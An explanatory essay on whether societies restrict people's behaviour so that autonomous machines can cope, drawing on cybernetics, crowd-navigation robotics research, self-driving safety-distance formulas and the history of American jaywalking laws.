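# Restricting Human Unpredictability So That Autonomous Systems Can Cope

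## What is the worry, and what forms do the restrictions take?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each step. Such systems work best when little happens that their designers did not foresee, but people often do unexpected things, such as stepping off kerbs, wandering across warehouse floors and writing in the margins of forms. Engineers can build the system to cope with this behaviour, or a company or government can restrict what people may do so that the system has to handle less of it. Restricting people can be cheaper, and the worry is that restrictions will spread one sensible-looking rule at a time, without anybody having decided that they should.

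When pedestrians might step into the road from behind a parked van, the law can forbid them to do so, as jaywalking laws do, or require cars to be able to brake for them. A US regulation, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, requires automatic emergency braking for pedestrians on all new light vehicles. One of its test scenarios has a pedestrian cross the road from behind an obstruction, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The law firm Nelson Mullins says in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that most manufacturers must comply by September 1, 2029.

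Both rules aim to reduce collisions, and a country can have both, but they differ in who has to change. The braking rule makes the carmaker pay for sensors and software, while pedestrians can carry on much as before. The jaywalking law leaves the car as it is and makes pedestrians walk to the crossing. Someone always bears the duty to adapt, meaning the cost and effort of changing so that people and machines can share a setting.

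### Adapting the machine or adapting its surroundings

In a 1960 essay on whether machines would come to manage corporations, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described two ways to get a mechanism to work in a complex and changing setting. One can design flexibility into the mechanism, or one can simplify and steady the setting: "We can adapt organism to environment or environment to organism." *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) illustrates both approaches with the crossing of North America. The early western explorers walked and climbed, relying on the flexibility of the human leg. The railway companies altered the terrain, because a locomotive hauls heavy loads very fast but is useless on rough ground. Laying track became worth the expense only once enough people were heading west. On this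 account, the choice between the two approaches depended on money and traffic at least as much as on engineering knowledge.

David Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, calls the railway companies' solution environmental control, which means simplifying a machine's surroundings instead of making the machine more flexible. Robots can fit windscreens on a car assembly line because every frame arrives in the same place and condition. Technicians fit the replacements because broken windscreens in used cars vary too much for a robot. Cars also depend on environmental control. Autor cites a figure of about 43,000 square miles for the area of roads, car parks and other hard surfaces in the lower 48 US states, roughly the land area of Ohio.

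Autor's other route is machine learning, Simon's flexible mechanism, in which software infers from many examples the rules that nobody can write down. Autor's two routes can be hard to tell apart from outside. The Google car of 2014 looked as adaptable as a human driver, but it steered by comparing its sensor readings with maps that engineers had prepared by hand. It signalled for its human operator if, for example, a police officer was directing traffic where the map had a signal. Autor likened it to "a train running on invisible tracks". That description of self-driving cars is twelve years old, but a system can still seem to adapt when people have done much of the adapting for it.

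The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this practice "enveloping", which means building surroundings around what a machine can handle. The term comes from robotics, where a robot's envelope is the three-dimensional space within which it can work. *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (Floridi, 2019) gives the example of the dishwasher, which is a simple mechanism in a watertight box rather than an android standing at the sink. The box serves the same purpose as a train's track. An airport can run a driverless shuttle because its operators control nearly everything on the route. Floridi doubts that the school bus in a country village will become driverless, because its driver has to manage snow and lost satellite signals.

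Enveloping also turns tasks that need a lot of dexterity, such as tying a shoelace, into tasks that need little dexterity but many steps, such as washing up, which suit machines better. Nike's 2016 self-lacing shoe, for example, has a sensor, a motor and cables built in, so no robot has to tie the laces. Software also operates in envelopes. Floridi, in *Enveloping the World*, mentions financial markets and online commerce, where all the relevant data are machine-readable and programs can decide and act in fractions of a second.

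Most changes made to suit machines restrict nobody. The dishwasher and the motorised shoe leave people as free as they were, and the asphalt changed the land. The worry arises when the unpredictable part of a machine's surroundings is a person. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) saw a risk that technologies would "constrain us to adjust to them" because they would not work otherwise. His fairly relaxed advice is to become aware of the problem, reject the worst distortions, and knowingly tolerate others when they matter little or a better design is on its way.

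In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) describes a change that goes deeper than surroundings or even behaviour. He calls it reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". People want one thing, find that the available technique delivers something a little different, and come to want that instead. His best example is the computer-scored school examination. The scoring machine registers only pencil marks in boxes, so high-school seniors spend much of their time practising for such tests. By the 1970s there was real concern that students' writing was getting worse because the tests did not measure it. A school that set out to educate its pupils ends up aiming at scores, and may not notice the change. Reverse adaptation is harder to document than a fence or a traffic law, because doing so requires evidence about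 what people used to want.

### Four forms of restriction

Restrictions on people for the sake of machines take four main forms.

- Keeping people out of a space: a fence closes off the floor where an industrial robot swings its arm.
- Requiring people to be detectable: a US proposal would give some drones the right of way, meaning that the other craft must yield, over aircraft that do not broadcast their position.
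- Prescribing their conduct: pedestrians may cross only at marked places.
- Narrowing their discretion, the room a person has by law or custom to judge a case and act on that judgement: a claims officer may choose only among the outcomes that a program offers.

One workplace can combine several of these restrictions. Autor describes the warehouses of Kiva Systems, a robotics firm that Amazon bought in 2012, where robots carry whole racks of shelves across a level floor to the people who stock and pack them. Software specifies exactly where the stocker places each item, and a laser pointer shows the picker which one to take out. Pickers in ordinary warehouses ran and climbed among the shelves, while workers at Kiva stay at their stations and software prescribes much of what they do. It is debatable whether this is a loss, since the older job was hot and exhausting.

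The forms also differ in whom they burden and how. A fence or a crossing rule burdens the person it restricts. Making people detectable requires equipment and reveals where they are, possibly to more parties than the machine that needed to know. Narrowing workers' discretion often does the most harm to someone other than the worker. Autor gives the familiar example of a caller who calls a software firm for help and reaches a technician who knows only what is on the screen. The technician has lost the freedom to solve problems, and a caller with an unusual problem gets no answer. Complaints from the restricted workers are therefore a poor guide to how much harm this form does.

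### Safety rules, prediction and persuasion

Many rules that limit people near machines fall outside this topic. A useful test is whether the rule would become unnecessary if the machine were better at perceiving people, predicting what they will do, or slowing down for them. A fence around an electrical substation fails this test, because high voltage is dangerous however well anyone predicts a trespasser's movements. A seat belt rule also fails, because wearing a belt doesn't make a person easier for the car to predict. A fence around a robot arm passes, because the factory might remove it if the arm could reliably sense a person and stop in time.

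The answer to the test is more often a matter of degree than a clear yes or no. Keeping people off railway tracks is partly an ordinary safety rule, because a train can't swerve, however intelligent it is, and a heavy train needs a long distance to stop. But the stopping distance depends on speed, and the operator chose the speed. A train at walking pace could run among people, though it would be nearly useless. Speed therefore counts among the machine's limits wherever somebody could have set it lower.

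Systems that predict or persuade people are a separate concern. A film service that guesses what a viewer will like copes with human variety, and the viewer can ignore the guess. A system that influences people's wishes may well make them more predictable, and it raises serious questions about privacy and manipulation, but it removes no options. A restriction, by contrast, penalizes people who do not comply, with a fine, a lost right of way, a refused service or a lost job.

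Winner's example of examinations is a borderline case. No law requires students to practise multiple-choice questions, but Winner observes that people and institutions must meet the requirements of the measuring technique or go without a proper evaluation, which is a serious loss for a student who wants a university place. Conditions of access like this one count as restrictions even though nobody has issued an order.

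### Four claims that need separate evidence

People who voice the worry tend to treat four claims as one: that such restrictions have happened, that the limits or speed of machines caused them, that capable AI will lead to similar restrictions, and that the restrictions are wrong or badly governed. Someone can accept any one of these claims and deny the next.

Showing that restrictions have happened mostly requires finding the rule, its date and what people could do before it. Autor's example of asphalt and Floridi's of the dishwasher are strong evidence that people remake their surroundings for machines, but they are not evidence that people change the rules for one another.

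The cause of a restriction is harder to establish. An industry may want the road space, an insurer may want fewer claims, and an agency may want to treat like cases alike. Any of these motives could produce the same rule, even if a machine's shortcomings played no part. Standardisation may also come before the machine. Langlois, following Adam Smith and later economists, describes how the division of labour broke craft work into narrow, standardised steps, which machines could then take over. In such cases, managers had already made the workers predictable before the machines arrived. Similarly, an office might standardise its decisions for the sake of fairness and buy the software ten years later. Jaywalking laws complicate the matter in another way, because the cars had human drivers. If a machine's limits explain those laws, the relevant limits were speed and braking, not poor artificial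 judgement.

The claim about capable AI is a forecast. It covers vehicles, robots and AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps by using software, websites or other tools. Floridi's account gives a reason for optimism, because machines with more sophisticated capacities need less enveloping. But Langlois argued in 2002 that building narrow machines would still make economic sense whether or not engineers could build broad ones, for the same reason that railways laid track. Simon had already predicted in 1960 that machines would be technically able to replace people in any function of an organisation within 25 years, but he insisted that this left open how people would use them.

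The main question is whether coping with people gets easier faster than restricting them does. Cheap, capable AI clearly makes coping easier, but it might also make restriction easier by helping to watch people and check that they comply. Even a system that understands people very well may act too fast for them to take part, as trading programs do. The sociologist of technology Jack Stilgoe makes a related complaint about self-driving cars in *Seeing Like a Tesla*. He argues that the policy debate has centred on whether they are safer than human drivers, while the harder long-term question is what sort of world they might make possible or require.

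The first three claims don't show that a restriction is wrong. Some restrictions are well worth having, such as a fence that protects people from crushed limbs. But a rule that does more good than harm can still be badly governed if the people who must adapt had no say in it, or if nobody reviews it once the machine has improved.

Winner argues that technology can be hard to steer without nobody being in control, since people still want, choose and act at every stage. But by the time they ask whether they are using a system well or badly, its construction has already settled many of the questions worth asking. For the pedestrian behind the van, the decisions that matter come early, when somebody writes the braking test or drafts the crossing law.

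## Why do machines work better when people are predictable?

A machine that works among people needs a suitable response to whatever they do. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out how many responses that takes and called the result the law of requisite variety. It is the central idea of his textbook on control in animals and machines, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

### Counting disturbances and responses

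Ashby describes a game in which one player, the disturbance, picks a row in a table. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. The regulator tries to get the same outcome every time, or at least one of a few acceptable ones. A thermostat is a regulator that responds to draughts and sunshine, and a cyclist is one that responds to gusts of wind.

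Suppose a regulator faces 12 kinds of disturbance and has 4 possible responses, and that any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Each response can then produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so the 4 responses together can produce it for at most 4 of the 12. The regulator therefore can't reduce the number of different outcomes below 12 ÷ 4 = 3. If only one outcome is acceptable, it fails against at least 8 disturbances.

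Engineers can hold the outcome fixed by raising the number of responses from 4 to 12, or somebody can cut the number of disturbances from 12 to 4. This is Simon's choice between adapting the mechanism and adapting its surroundings, and the arithmetic doesn't show which is better.

The result depends on some assumptions that real machines often don't meet. Ashby relaxes the condition that no outcome repeats within a column. If each outcome appears three times in every column, the minimum in the example falls from three outcomes to one. A tortoise's shell works like this, since a bite and a blow both do little harm. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online encyclopedia entry, calls this effect buffering. The regulator must also recognise the disturbance before it responds. A robot with 12 good responses and a camera that can tell only 4 situations apart does no better than a robot with 4 responses.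 The simple version of the law depends on the number of kinds of disturbance, not how often each one happens, though Ashby also proves a version that allows for frequency.

A small restriction on behaviour can remove the need to observe it. In one exercise, an opponent has five moves and the player has four replies. While all five moves are allowed, the player has to watch the opponent and choose a reply accordingly. If the opponent never makes the fifth move, the same reply wins every time, so the player can stop watching. Similarly, a robot arm behind a fence can repeat its motion without sensing its surroundings as long as nobody walks in.

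Ashby lists three options for a regulator that faces more variety than it can handle: accept lower standards, enlarge the regulator, or look for a constraint, meaning a regularity that makes the real variety smaller than it seemed. People on a pavement could turn round at any moment, but mostly they keep walking the way they are facing. Software that learns this habit has found a constraint without anyone having to change. A rule against turning round would help the machine just as much, but it would stop people from doing something they used to do. The law of requisite variety applies equally to both cases, so it doesn't by itself justify restricting anybody.

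### The freezing robot

A slow robot can deal with almost any situation by stopping. Whether a person steps left, turns back or drops a bag, a stationary robot is unlikely to hurt them. But a robot that stops whenever it is unsure may never cross the room.

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's planning software classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot halts or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, usually when a good path exists.

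For example, two people might be walking towards a robot in a corridor four metres wide, one a metre from the left wall and the other a metre from the right. The robot's software predicts each person's path, but their direction is uncertain, so the zone where each might be widens by half a metre per second on either side. After one second each zone is a metre wide. After two seconds each is two metres wide, and together they fill the corridor. A planner that must avoid every zone where a person might be then has no path through. A robot half a metre wide runs out of room sooner, after a second and a half, and the width of the walkers' bodies reduces the space further.

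Predicting each person's movement better would slow the spread of the zones. If they spread half as fast, the corridor takes four seconds to fill instead of two, which might be long enough for the robot to get past. But Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, a doctoral thesis that develops the earlier paper, argues that better prediction doesn't address the main cause of the problem. Even if the robot knew exactly where each person was heading, it would find no gap between people walking shoulder to shoulder. In one cafeteria run, a robot that expected no cooperation swerved so far out of people's way that it hit a wall, while the people around it were slipping past one another.

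People get through crowds because they make room for one another. A forecast that treats each person separately leaves this out and, in effect, predicts what people would do if the robot were not there. Trautman's method instead forecasts everyone's paths together, including the robot's. It starts with a probability distribution over the whole paths each person might take, then favours combinations in which people and robot move around one another. The software samples many such combinations and steers the robot along its part of a likely one. In the corridor, a likely combination has each walker drifting a little towards the nearer wall while the robot passes between them.

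Trautman tested a cooperative method of robot navigation in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours, over 488 runs. Near one person per square metre, the best version of the method performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted people well but expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner, which reacted to people without forecasting their cooperation, could not cope above 0.55 people per square metre. Overhead cameras in the building helped the robot by tracking the diners, a modest case of enveloping that restricted nobody's movements.

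Research in 2025 and 2026 has moved to denser crowds. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained a simulated robot among 11 to 16 pedestrians in a space three metres square and tested it with as many as 21, or 2.33 per square metre. The training penalised the robot for entering people's personal space, but less heavily as the crowd thickened, so that caution would not make it freeze. It reached its goal without a collision in 96% of runs with 11 pedestrians and 86% with 21, and it spent less than 1% of its time frozen. A classical geometric planner succeeded in 75% of runs with 21 pedestrians, even though it received everyone's exact position and speed. The new robot is a large improvement on robots that freeze, but in the densest crowd it still failed in about one run in seven, mostly by bumping into somebody. It isn't ready for a hospital corridor at shift change,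 the setting Zhang and colleagues use to motivate the work.

Other projects use the order that crowds already have. The robot in *HiCrowd* (2026) joins a stream of people going its way instead of treating everyone as an obstacle. This is an example of Ashby's search for a constraint. The robot froze much less in tests on recorded and synthetic crowds, and the researchers have run it in a public museum and at Expo 2025 in Osaka. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) describes software that estimates how cooperative each pedestrian is and adjusts how far ahead the robot plans.

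Simulated crowds are an imperfect guide because someone has to decide how the simulated people treat the robot. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) uses a benchmark in which 20 people move about a space 12 metres square and ignore the robot completely. This prevents the robot from scoring well by barging through while people dodge it. But because nobody makes room, the benchmark can't show whether a robot can account for people who do.

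*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 people, working in pairs, built block towers at tables around a space 3.5 metres square while a robot drove between the tables. The robot used five forecasting methods, which ranged from ignoring people to relying on their cooperation. More accurate forecasts did not make the people or the team more productive. Teams got more done with the robot that ignored people than with either of the models built around cooperation. The most likely explanation is that people avoided the robot themselves.

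Stratton and colleagues also measured who moved to prevent collisions. At both study sites, the robot did more of this than the people did. In Michigan, where the robot weighed about 25 kilograms, people on average moved slightly towards a collision with it. People were more accommodating in Toulouse, where the robot weighed 227 kilograms. The researchers suspect that size played a part but couldn't separate it from other differences between the sites. If they are right, people may do more of the adapting around a heavy machine, even if no rule requires it.

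Trautman's remedy therefore puts a burden on people. A robot programmed to assume that people will make room gets through crowds in which a more cautious one would freeze, but only if people do step aside. In Toulouse, people did some of the robot's work of avoiding collisions without being ordered to. They took less direct routes when the robot moved faster, and they reported more discomfort when it drove faster and straighter.

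### Speed and volume

Stratton and colleagues limited both robots to 0.3 metres per second, so that stopping was nearly always an option. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) and braking at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop. Braking at that speed cannot protect against everything people do, so the car has to leave room in advance for what they might do.

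Engineers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, worked out how much room. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas, and the simplest of them gives the safe distance behind another car:

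d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car ahead. The response time is ρ, and a is the most that the car behind might accelerate before it responds. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car ahead brakes no harder than B. The first three terms add up to the distance the car behind travels before it stops, and the last term is the distance the car ahead travels before it stops. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero.

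Suppose one car is following another and both are doing 20 metres per second. The car behind takes half a second to respond, accelerating at 3 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 4. It covers 10.4 metres before braking and 57.8 metres while braking, which makes 68.2 metres. If the car ahead may brake at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 25 metres, so the gap has to be 43.2 metres. If it can be relied on not to brake harder than 6, it takes 33.3 metres to stop, and a gap of 34.8 metres is enough.

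The value of being able to rely on the other driver grows with the square of the speed:

| Speed of both cars | Gap if the car ahead may brake at 8 m/s² | Gap if it brakes at 6 m/s² at most | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15.7 m | 13.6 m | 2.1 m |
| 20 m/s | 43.2 m | 34.8 m | 8.3 m |
| 30 m/s | 83.2 m | 64.4 m | 18.8 m |

Shorter gaps let a road carry more cars. If cars are five metres long and all keep exactly the minimum gap at 20 metres per second, a lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour with the longer gap and 1,800 with the shorter one. Limiting what other drivers may do, or what a machine must allow for, therefore increases capacity by a fifth without any new road.

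Improving the machine can shorten the gap more. If the car behind reliably brakes at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, and the car ahead may still brake at 8, the gap falls from 43.2 metres to 23.9. But harder braking throws passengers forward and surprises whoever is following. Quicker reactions help less. Even with no response time, the gap in the original example would still be 25 metres, because that distance depends on tyres and brakes, which better software can't change.

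The braking limit of 6 in the formula is an assumption, and the guarantee no longer holds if a driver brakes at 8. If a child runs into the road and the driver ahead brakes as hard as the car can, a self-driving car that has kept its 34.8 metres may hit that car from behind, but under these rules it has still behaved properly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise that the limit is a matter of policy and want regulators to choose it. A very high limit makes for "extremely defensive driving", and an infinite one means treating every car ahead as if it were standing still. By choosing the limit, regulators would decide which human conduct the machine must be ready for, a question that standards and courts discuss in terms of reasonably foreseeable behaviour.

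An autonomous car has to assume some limits on what other drivers will do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, surrounded by other cars, cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. A rule against ever being in that position would keep the car parked, which is another case of the freezing robot problem. Rules can provide a narrower guarantee. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a computer-checked proof that cars following the distance rule do not collide along the direction of travel if the assumptions about other drivers hold.

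Lanes and traffic rules also simplify a self-driving car's calculations. In Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the car calculates an acceleration limit for each neighbouring car separately, then applies the strictest one. If five neighbours have three possible moves each, it has 15 cases to check. In a dense crowd, dodging one person can put a robot in another's path, so its planner may have to consider combinations of moves. Five people with three moves each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Motorists accepted lanes long before any software needed them, and self-driving cars now benefit from them.

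Factories are also sensitive to surprises, even when no one is in physical danger. Langlois observes that production systems become more vulnerable to stray variation as their throughput rises. An assembly line built for square pegs may stop completely when a round one arrives, whereas a craftsman would file it to fit.

Part of the reason is that a stoppage loses more output when a system is faster. Langlois gives figures for pin-making. Adam Smith's ten workers made about 48,000 pins a day, so stopping for ten minutes of an eight-hour day would have lost them about a thousand pins. By 1980 one person could supervise 24 machines, each making 500 pins a minute, and stopping them all for ten minutes lost 120,000 pins. The owner of a faster system therefore has more to gain from preventing each interruption, including those that people cause. Similarly, one person in the wrong place on a railway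 or motorway can hold up thousands of others.

Some fast systems rely on people to absorb variation instead of shutting it out. Langlois describes how firms surround an assembly line with maintenance crews, toolmakers and managers to absorb surprises before they reach it. He thinks firms can never eliminate uncertainty and can at best push it up to people with the flexibility to deal with it. His examples include a professor who reads an essay and sends the registrar a letter grade, which lets the registrar's system be simple and fast, and a physician who turns a confusing set of symptoms into a diagnosis that nurses and pharmacists can act on.

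## How did the motor car change what people may do in the street?

At the start of the twentieth century, people in American cities walked, stood about and played in the street much as they liked. By 1930 most of them accepted, gladly or not, that busy streets were for vehicles and that people on foot should keep to the crossings. In *Street Rivals* (2007), the historian Peter Norton argues that car dealers, manufacturers and motoring clubs campaigned for this change after city residents had tried to slow cars down.

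### The street before the car

Streets around 1900 held wagons, streetcars, pushcarts, pedestrians and children's games. By custom, anyone could use the roadway as long as they did not endanger or obstruct others. In *The Modern Moloch*, an episode of the podcast *99% Invisible*, Norton compares the old street to a city park, where people get by on shared understandings and few rules. Norton notes in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* that as late as 1914 the Chamber of Commerce in Rome, New York, had to ask people not to manicure their nails on the streetcar tracks.

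When cars arrived, the courts made drivers mostly responsible for avoiding collisions. In 1913 New York's Court of Appeals reasoned that motorists had to take most of the care because the size and weight of cars could make them a serious danger. In 1921 an Illinois judge struck down a Joliet rule that made pedestrians cross at right angles or on crosswalks. A New York traffic judge said in 1923, "Nobody has any inherent right to run an automobile at all." States also set low speed limits. In 1906 the median state limit for cities was 10 miles an hour, about the pace of traffic before cars.

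Drivers broke those limits easily, and many people died. Norton estimates that traffic accidents killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the decade before. About three quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians, and many were children. Cities held parades in their memory. A 1923 cartoon in a St Louis newspaper showed a driver kneeling before a car and offering it a bowl of dead children, as if to the god Moloch. Newspapers and juries mostly blamed the drivers.

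### Cincinnati votes on speed

Many people wanted to change the cars. In 1923 about 42,000 residents of Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for an ordinance requiring every car to carry a speed governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Norton told 99% Invisible that he couldn't swear all the signatures were real. The ordinance would have limited drivers' speed without restricting pedestrians.

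Stopping distances explain the appeal of governors. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 7 metres to stop from 10 miles an hour, 27 metres from 25 and 46 metres from 35. A governor would have ruled out the most dangerous speeds, though it would not have made the street as safe as it had once been. When the magazine *American City* surveyed police chiefs a few years later, 318 favoured governors and 161 opposed them, though the limits they suggested averaged about 35 miles an hour.

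The city's car businesses paid for a large "vote no" campaign, and in November 1923 voters rejected the ordinance by seven to one, according to the *Cincinnati Enquirer*. The petition still frightened the industry, which had begun to call itself "motordom". Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, had already warned his colleagues that anger over casualties could lead to "almost unbearable restrictions" on cars. He wanted to persuade people that streets were made for vehicles.

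### Ridicule

Telling pedestrians where to walk had not worked. Cities had painted crosswalks since 1915, but most people ignored them. When police in Kansas City tried to keep people out of the roadway, some women hit the officers with their parasols, and the police relaxed enforcement.

Campaigners tried to embarrass people out of crossing the road in the wrong place. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a "jaywalker" was originally someone who didn't know how to walk in a city, often a nuisance to others on the pavement. Motoring clubs and safety campaigners spread the word in a new sense, to mean someone who crossed the road in the wrong place. In Syracuse in 1913, a man dressed as Santa Claus denounced careless pedestrians through a megaphone. In San Francisco in 1920, campaigners pulled people into mock courtrooms in the street and lectured them. Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids handed out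 cards explaining that cutting corners had been acceptable among horses but was now dangerous. In a New York parade, a Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker.

Many of the people who got these warning cards had broken no law, but their behavior no longer counted as normal. Some resented this, including a Michigan couple who collected about 15 cards by crossing everywhere except at the crosswalks.

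The industry also tried to influence the newspapers. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented all the big manufacturers except Ford, set up a news service in 1924. Reporters filled in its accident forms, and the chamber analysed them and sent back conclusions about who was at fault. Before the first forms came in, George Graham, the manufacturer behind the scheme, had announced that they would prove the pedestrian was usually to blame. Norton searched five large newspapers and found 124 articles using some form of "jaywalker" in 1924 alone, compared with 119 in all the years up to 1922. Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, noticed that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents, and suspected a smokescreen.

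### Los Angeles, and then everywhere else

The rule that lasted came from Los Angeles. Despite its name, the Los Angeles Traffic Commission was a private group in which car interests predominated. Its president, Paul Hoffman, sold Studebakers. In July 1924 the commission hired Miller McClintock, a former English teacher writing a Harvard doctorate on city traffic, to draft an ordinance. "I claim no altruism whatsoever for that early interest," Hoffman said in a 1956 speech that Norton quotes in Planetizen (2024).

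McClintock argued that fast traffic made jaywalking "almost suicidal". He was right about the danger, but he took the speed as given and expected pedestrians to change their behavior. The Cincinnati petitioners had looked at the same deaths and wanted cars to go slower.

His ordinance declared that roadways, apart from crosswalks and safety zones, were "primarily intended for the use of vehicles and street cars". In business districts, people could no longer cross between crosswalks and had to obey the signals. The mayor vetoed it, partly because turning cars would endanger people who had waited for their turn to cross, but the city council overrode him, according to an article reproduced on the blog Nostos Music (2025). The ordinance took effect on January 24, 1925. The first arrest came at two in the morning and cost the offender $5, according to Streetsblog USA's *Why Americans Don't Walk*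 (2025).

In return, pedestrians could raise a hand at crossings without signals to make drivers stop. The *Los Angeles Times* observed that nobody tried it, because no pedestrian believed the cars would stop.

The Automobile Club of Southern California persuaded the city to delay enforcing the new rules, and in the last week before enforcement began, every local radio station broadcast nightly talks on them. At first, police mostly blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, so that a crowd would turn and look. E. B. Lefferts of the club considered ridicule "far more effective than any other means". Avoiding arrests also kept cases away from judges, who might have ruled for the pedestrian under the common law. Police became stricter after some months, and by the following winter a visiting reporter found pedestrians obeying the signals and police arresting jaywalkers.

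Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, convened national meetings to write a model traffic law. Car industry groups heavily influenced the meetings, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2147* (2022), an analysis of a later reform bill. In 1927 and 1928 a committee chaired by a Cadillac salesman adapted the Los Angeles text into the Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance, which the Commerce Department issued. Twenty-three cities outside California had adopted all or part of it by late 1930, and New Jersey, New York and Wisconsin had made versions of it state law. The model was only a recommendation, so each council or legislature still had to vote on it, but it reached them under a federal department's name rather than a car dealer's.

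Norton argues that the new rules then justified further changes. Officials raised speed limits and treated people on foot as a cause of delay. They eventually removed many marked crosswalks, arguing that the paint gave pedestrians a false sense of security.

### How much of this was the industry's doing?

Norton's evidence is strongest on who wrote the Los Angeles ordinance and how it spread, and weaker on whether people would have kept the use of the roadway if nobody had campaigned against them.

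Some pedestrian rules came before the campaign. Kansas City passed an ordinance in 1911 with fines of $5 to $50, and KCUR's *Free to jaywalk* (2026) reports Norton's view that one concern was who would be liable when a car hit somebody. Minneapolis and Boston had pedestrian ordinances by 1910 but barely enforced them, Norton told Hill (2025) in *Walk*. City officials had their own reasons for wanting order. After Cleveland installed an early traffic light in 1914, the city's public safety director praised it for speeding up traffic and largely controlling how pedestrians crossed, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

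Safety campaigners wanted to reduce child deaths, and some of them concluded that the quickest way was to teach children to stay out of the road. The National Safety Council organised the first public safety week in St Louis, and its leaflets explained what a jaywalker was. The method came from factories. After new compensation laws made employers responsible for injuries, factory safety posters mocked a fictional careless worker called Otto Nobetter. Engineers and planners contributed too. In 1922 the editor of *Engineering News-Record*, a road construction journal, called for "a radical revision" of what city streets were for. The historian Clay McShane, whose work Norton draws on, found that city planners saw cars as the basis of the better city they hoped to design.

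Another explanation is public demand. Scott Bottles, in a 1987 book on Los Angeles, concluded that the public had decided to favour the car over mass transit. John Rae, a leading historian of the American car industry, wrote of a love affair with the motor vehicle. Both published before Norton, so they offer a rival account rather than a criticism of his, but their view has some merit. Americans owned 16 million cars by 1924. Cincinnati's seven-to-one vote is hard to attribute entirely to advertising. Los Angeles voters also approved a bond issue, proposed by the automobile club, for tunnels to take children under the road to school. Lefferts himself said that pedestrian control was not hard to sell to a "motor-minded" population.

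Norton answers that most city people who could afford a car in the early 1920s were not buying one, and that nobody held a referendum on the pedestrian rules. People could want a car, or vote against a 25-mile-an-hour cap, without wanting the police to whistle at those who crossed mid-block. Peter Baldwin's study of Hartford, Connecticut, found that pedestrians gave up the streets under pressure from new regulations and safety measures, which fits Norton's account better than Bottles's. Heitmann, reviewing Norton's book, accepted that organised interest groups decided how people would use the car.

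According to Norton, the cars themselves put the most direct pressure on pedestrians. Motorists could use the power of their cars to force people off the road wherever no police officer was there to stop them, and frightened parents called their children in. Most adults still crossed wherever they thought it safe, whatever the law said. The motor industry made the retreat from the street official and made pedestrians responsible for staying out of the way.

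This history has a serious limit as a precedent for autonomous systems, because these cars all had human drivers. Drivers in 1925 knew that a child might chase a ball off the kerb, but at 35 miles an hour they often couldn't stop in time. Jaywalking laws are therefore good evidence that governments will restrict people so that fast machines can stay fast. Self-driving cars may also misread what people are doing, and jaywalking laws are poor evidence about that problem.

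### Britain without the offence

Car use grew in Great Britain too, but the country never made crossing the road in the wrong place a general offence. Pedestrians may not walk on motorways, and under the Road Traffic Act 1988 they must stop when a police officer directing traffic tells them to. Otherwise the Highway Code, the official guide to the rules of the road, mostly just advises them where and how to cross. Since 2022 it has also told drivers to give way to people waiting to cross at a junction.

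Traffic pushed British pedestrians out of the middle of the road anyway, and it is why children don't play football on a busy London street. The law does penalise careless pedestrians, but it does so after an accident, by reducing their compensation. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), the UK Supreme Court put half the blame on a woman who, at 13, had stepped out from behind a school minibus into the path of a car, so she received half of full damages.

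About 400 pedestrians a year die on British roads, roughly 0.6 for every 100,000 people. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) projects an American rate of 1.97 for 2025. The gap doesn't measure the effect of jaywalking laws, because streets, vehicles and walking habits also differ between the two countries, but it makes it hard to argue that a country needs such laws to keep pedestrians alive.

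### Repeal

Several American state and city governments have recently loosened the restrictions on pedestrians that took hold in the 1920s. In 2021, Virginia barred police from stopping people merely for jaywalking, Kansas City repealed its jaywalking ordinance in May, and Nevada replaced a misdemeanour with a $100 civil fine in June. California's governor signed a law in 2022 that lets police stop a pedestrian only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision. Denver's council voted to decriminalise jaywalking in early 2023, and New York City followed in October 2024.

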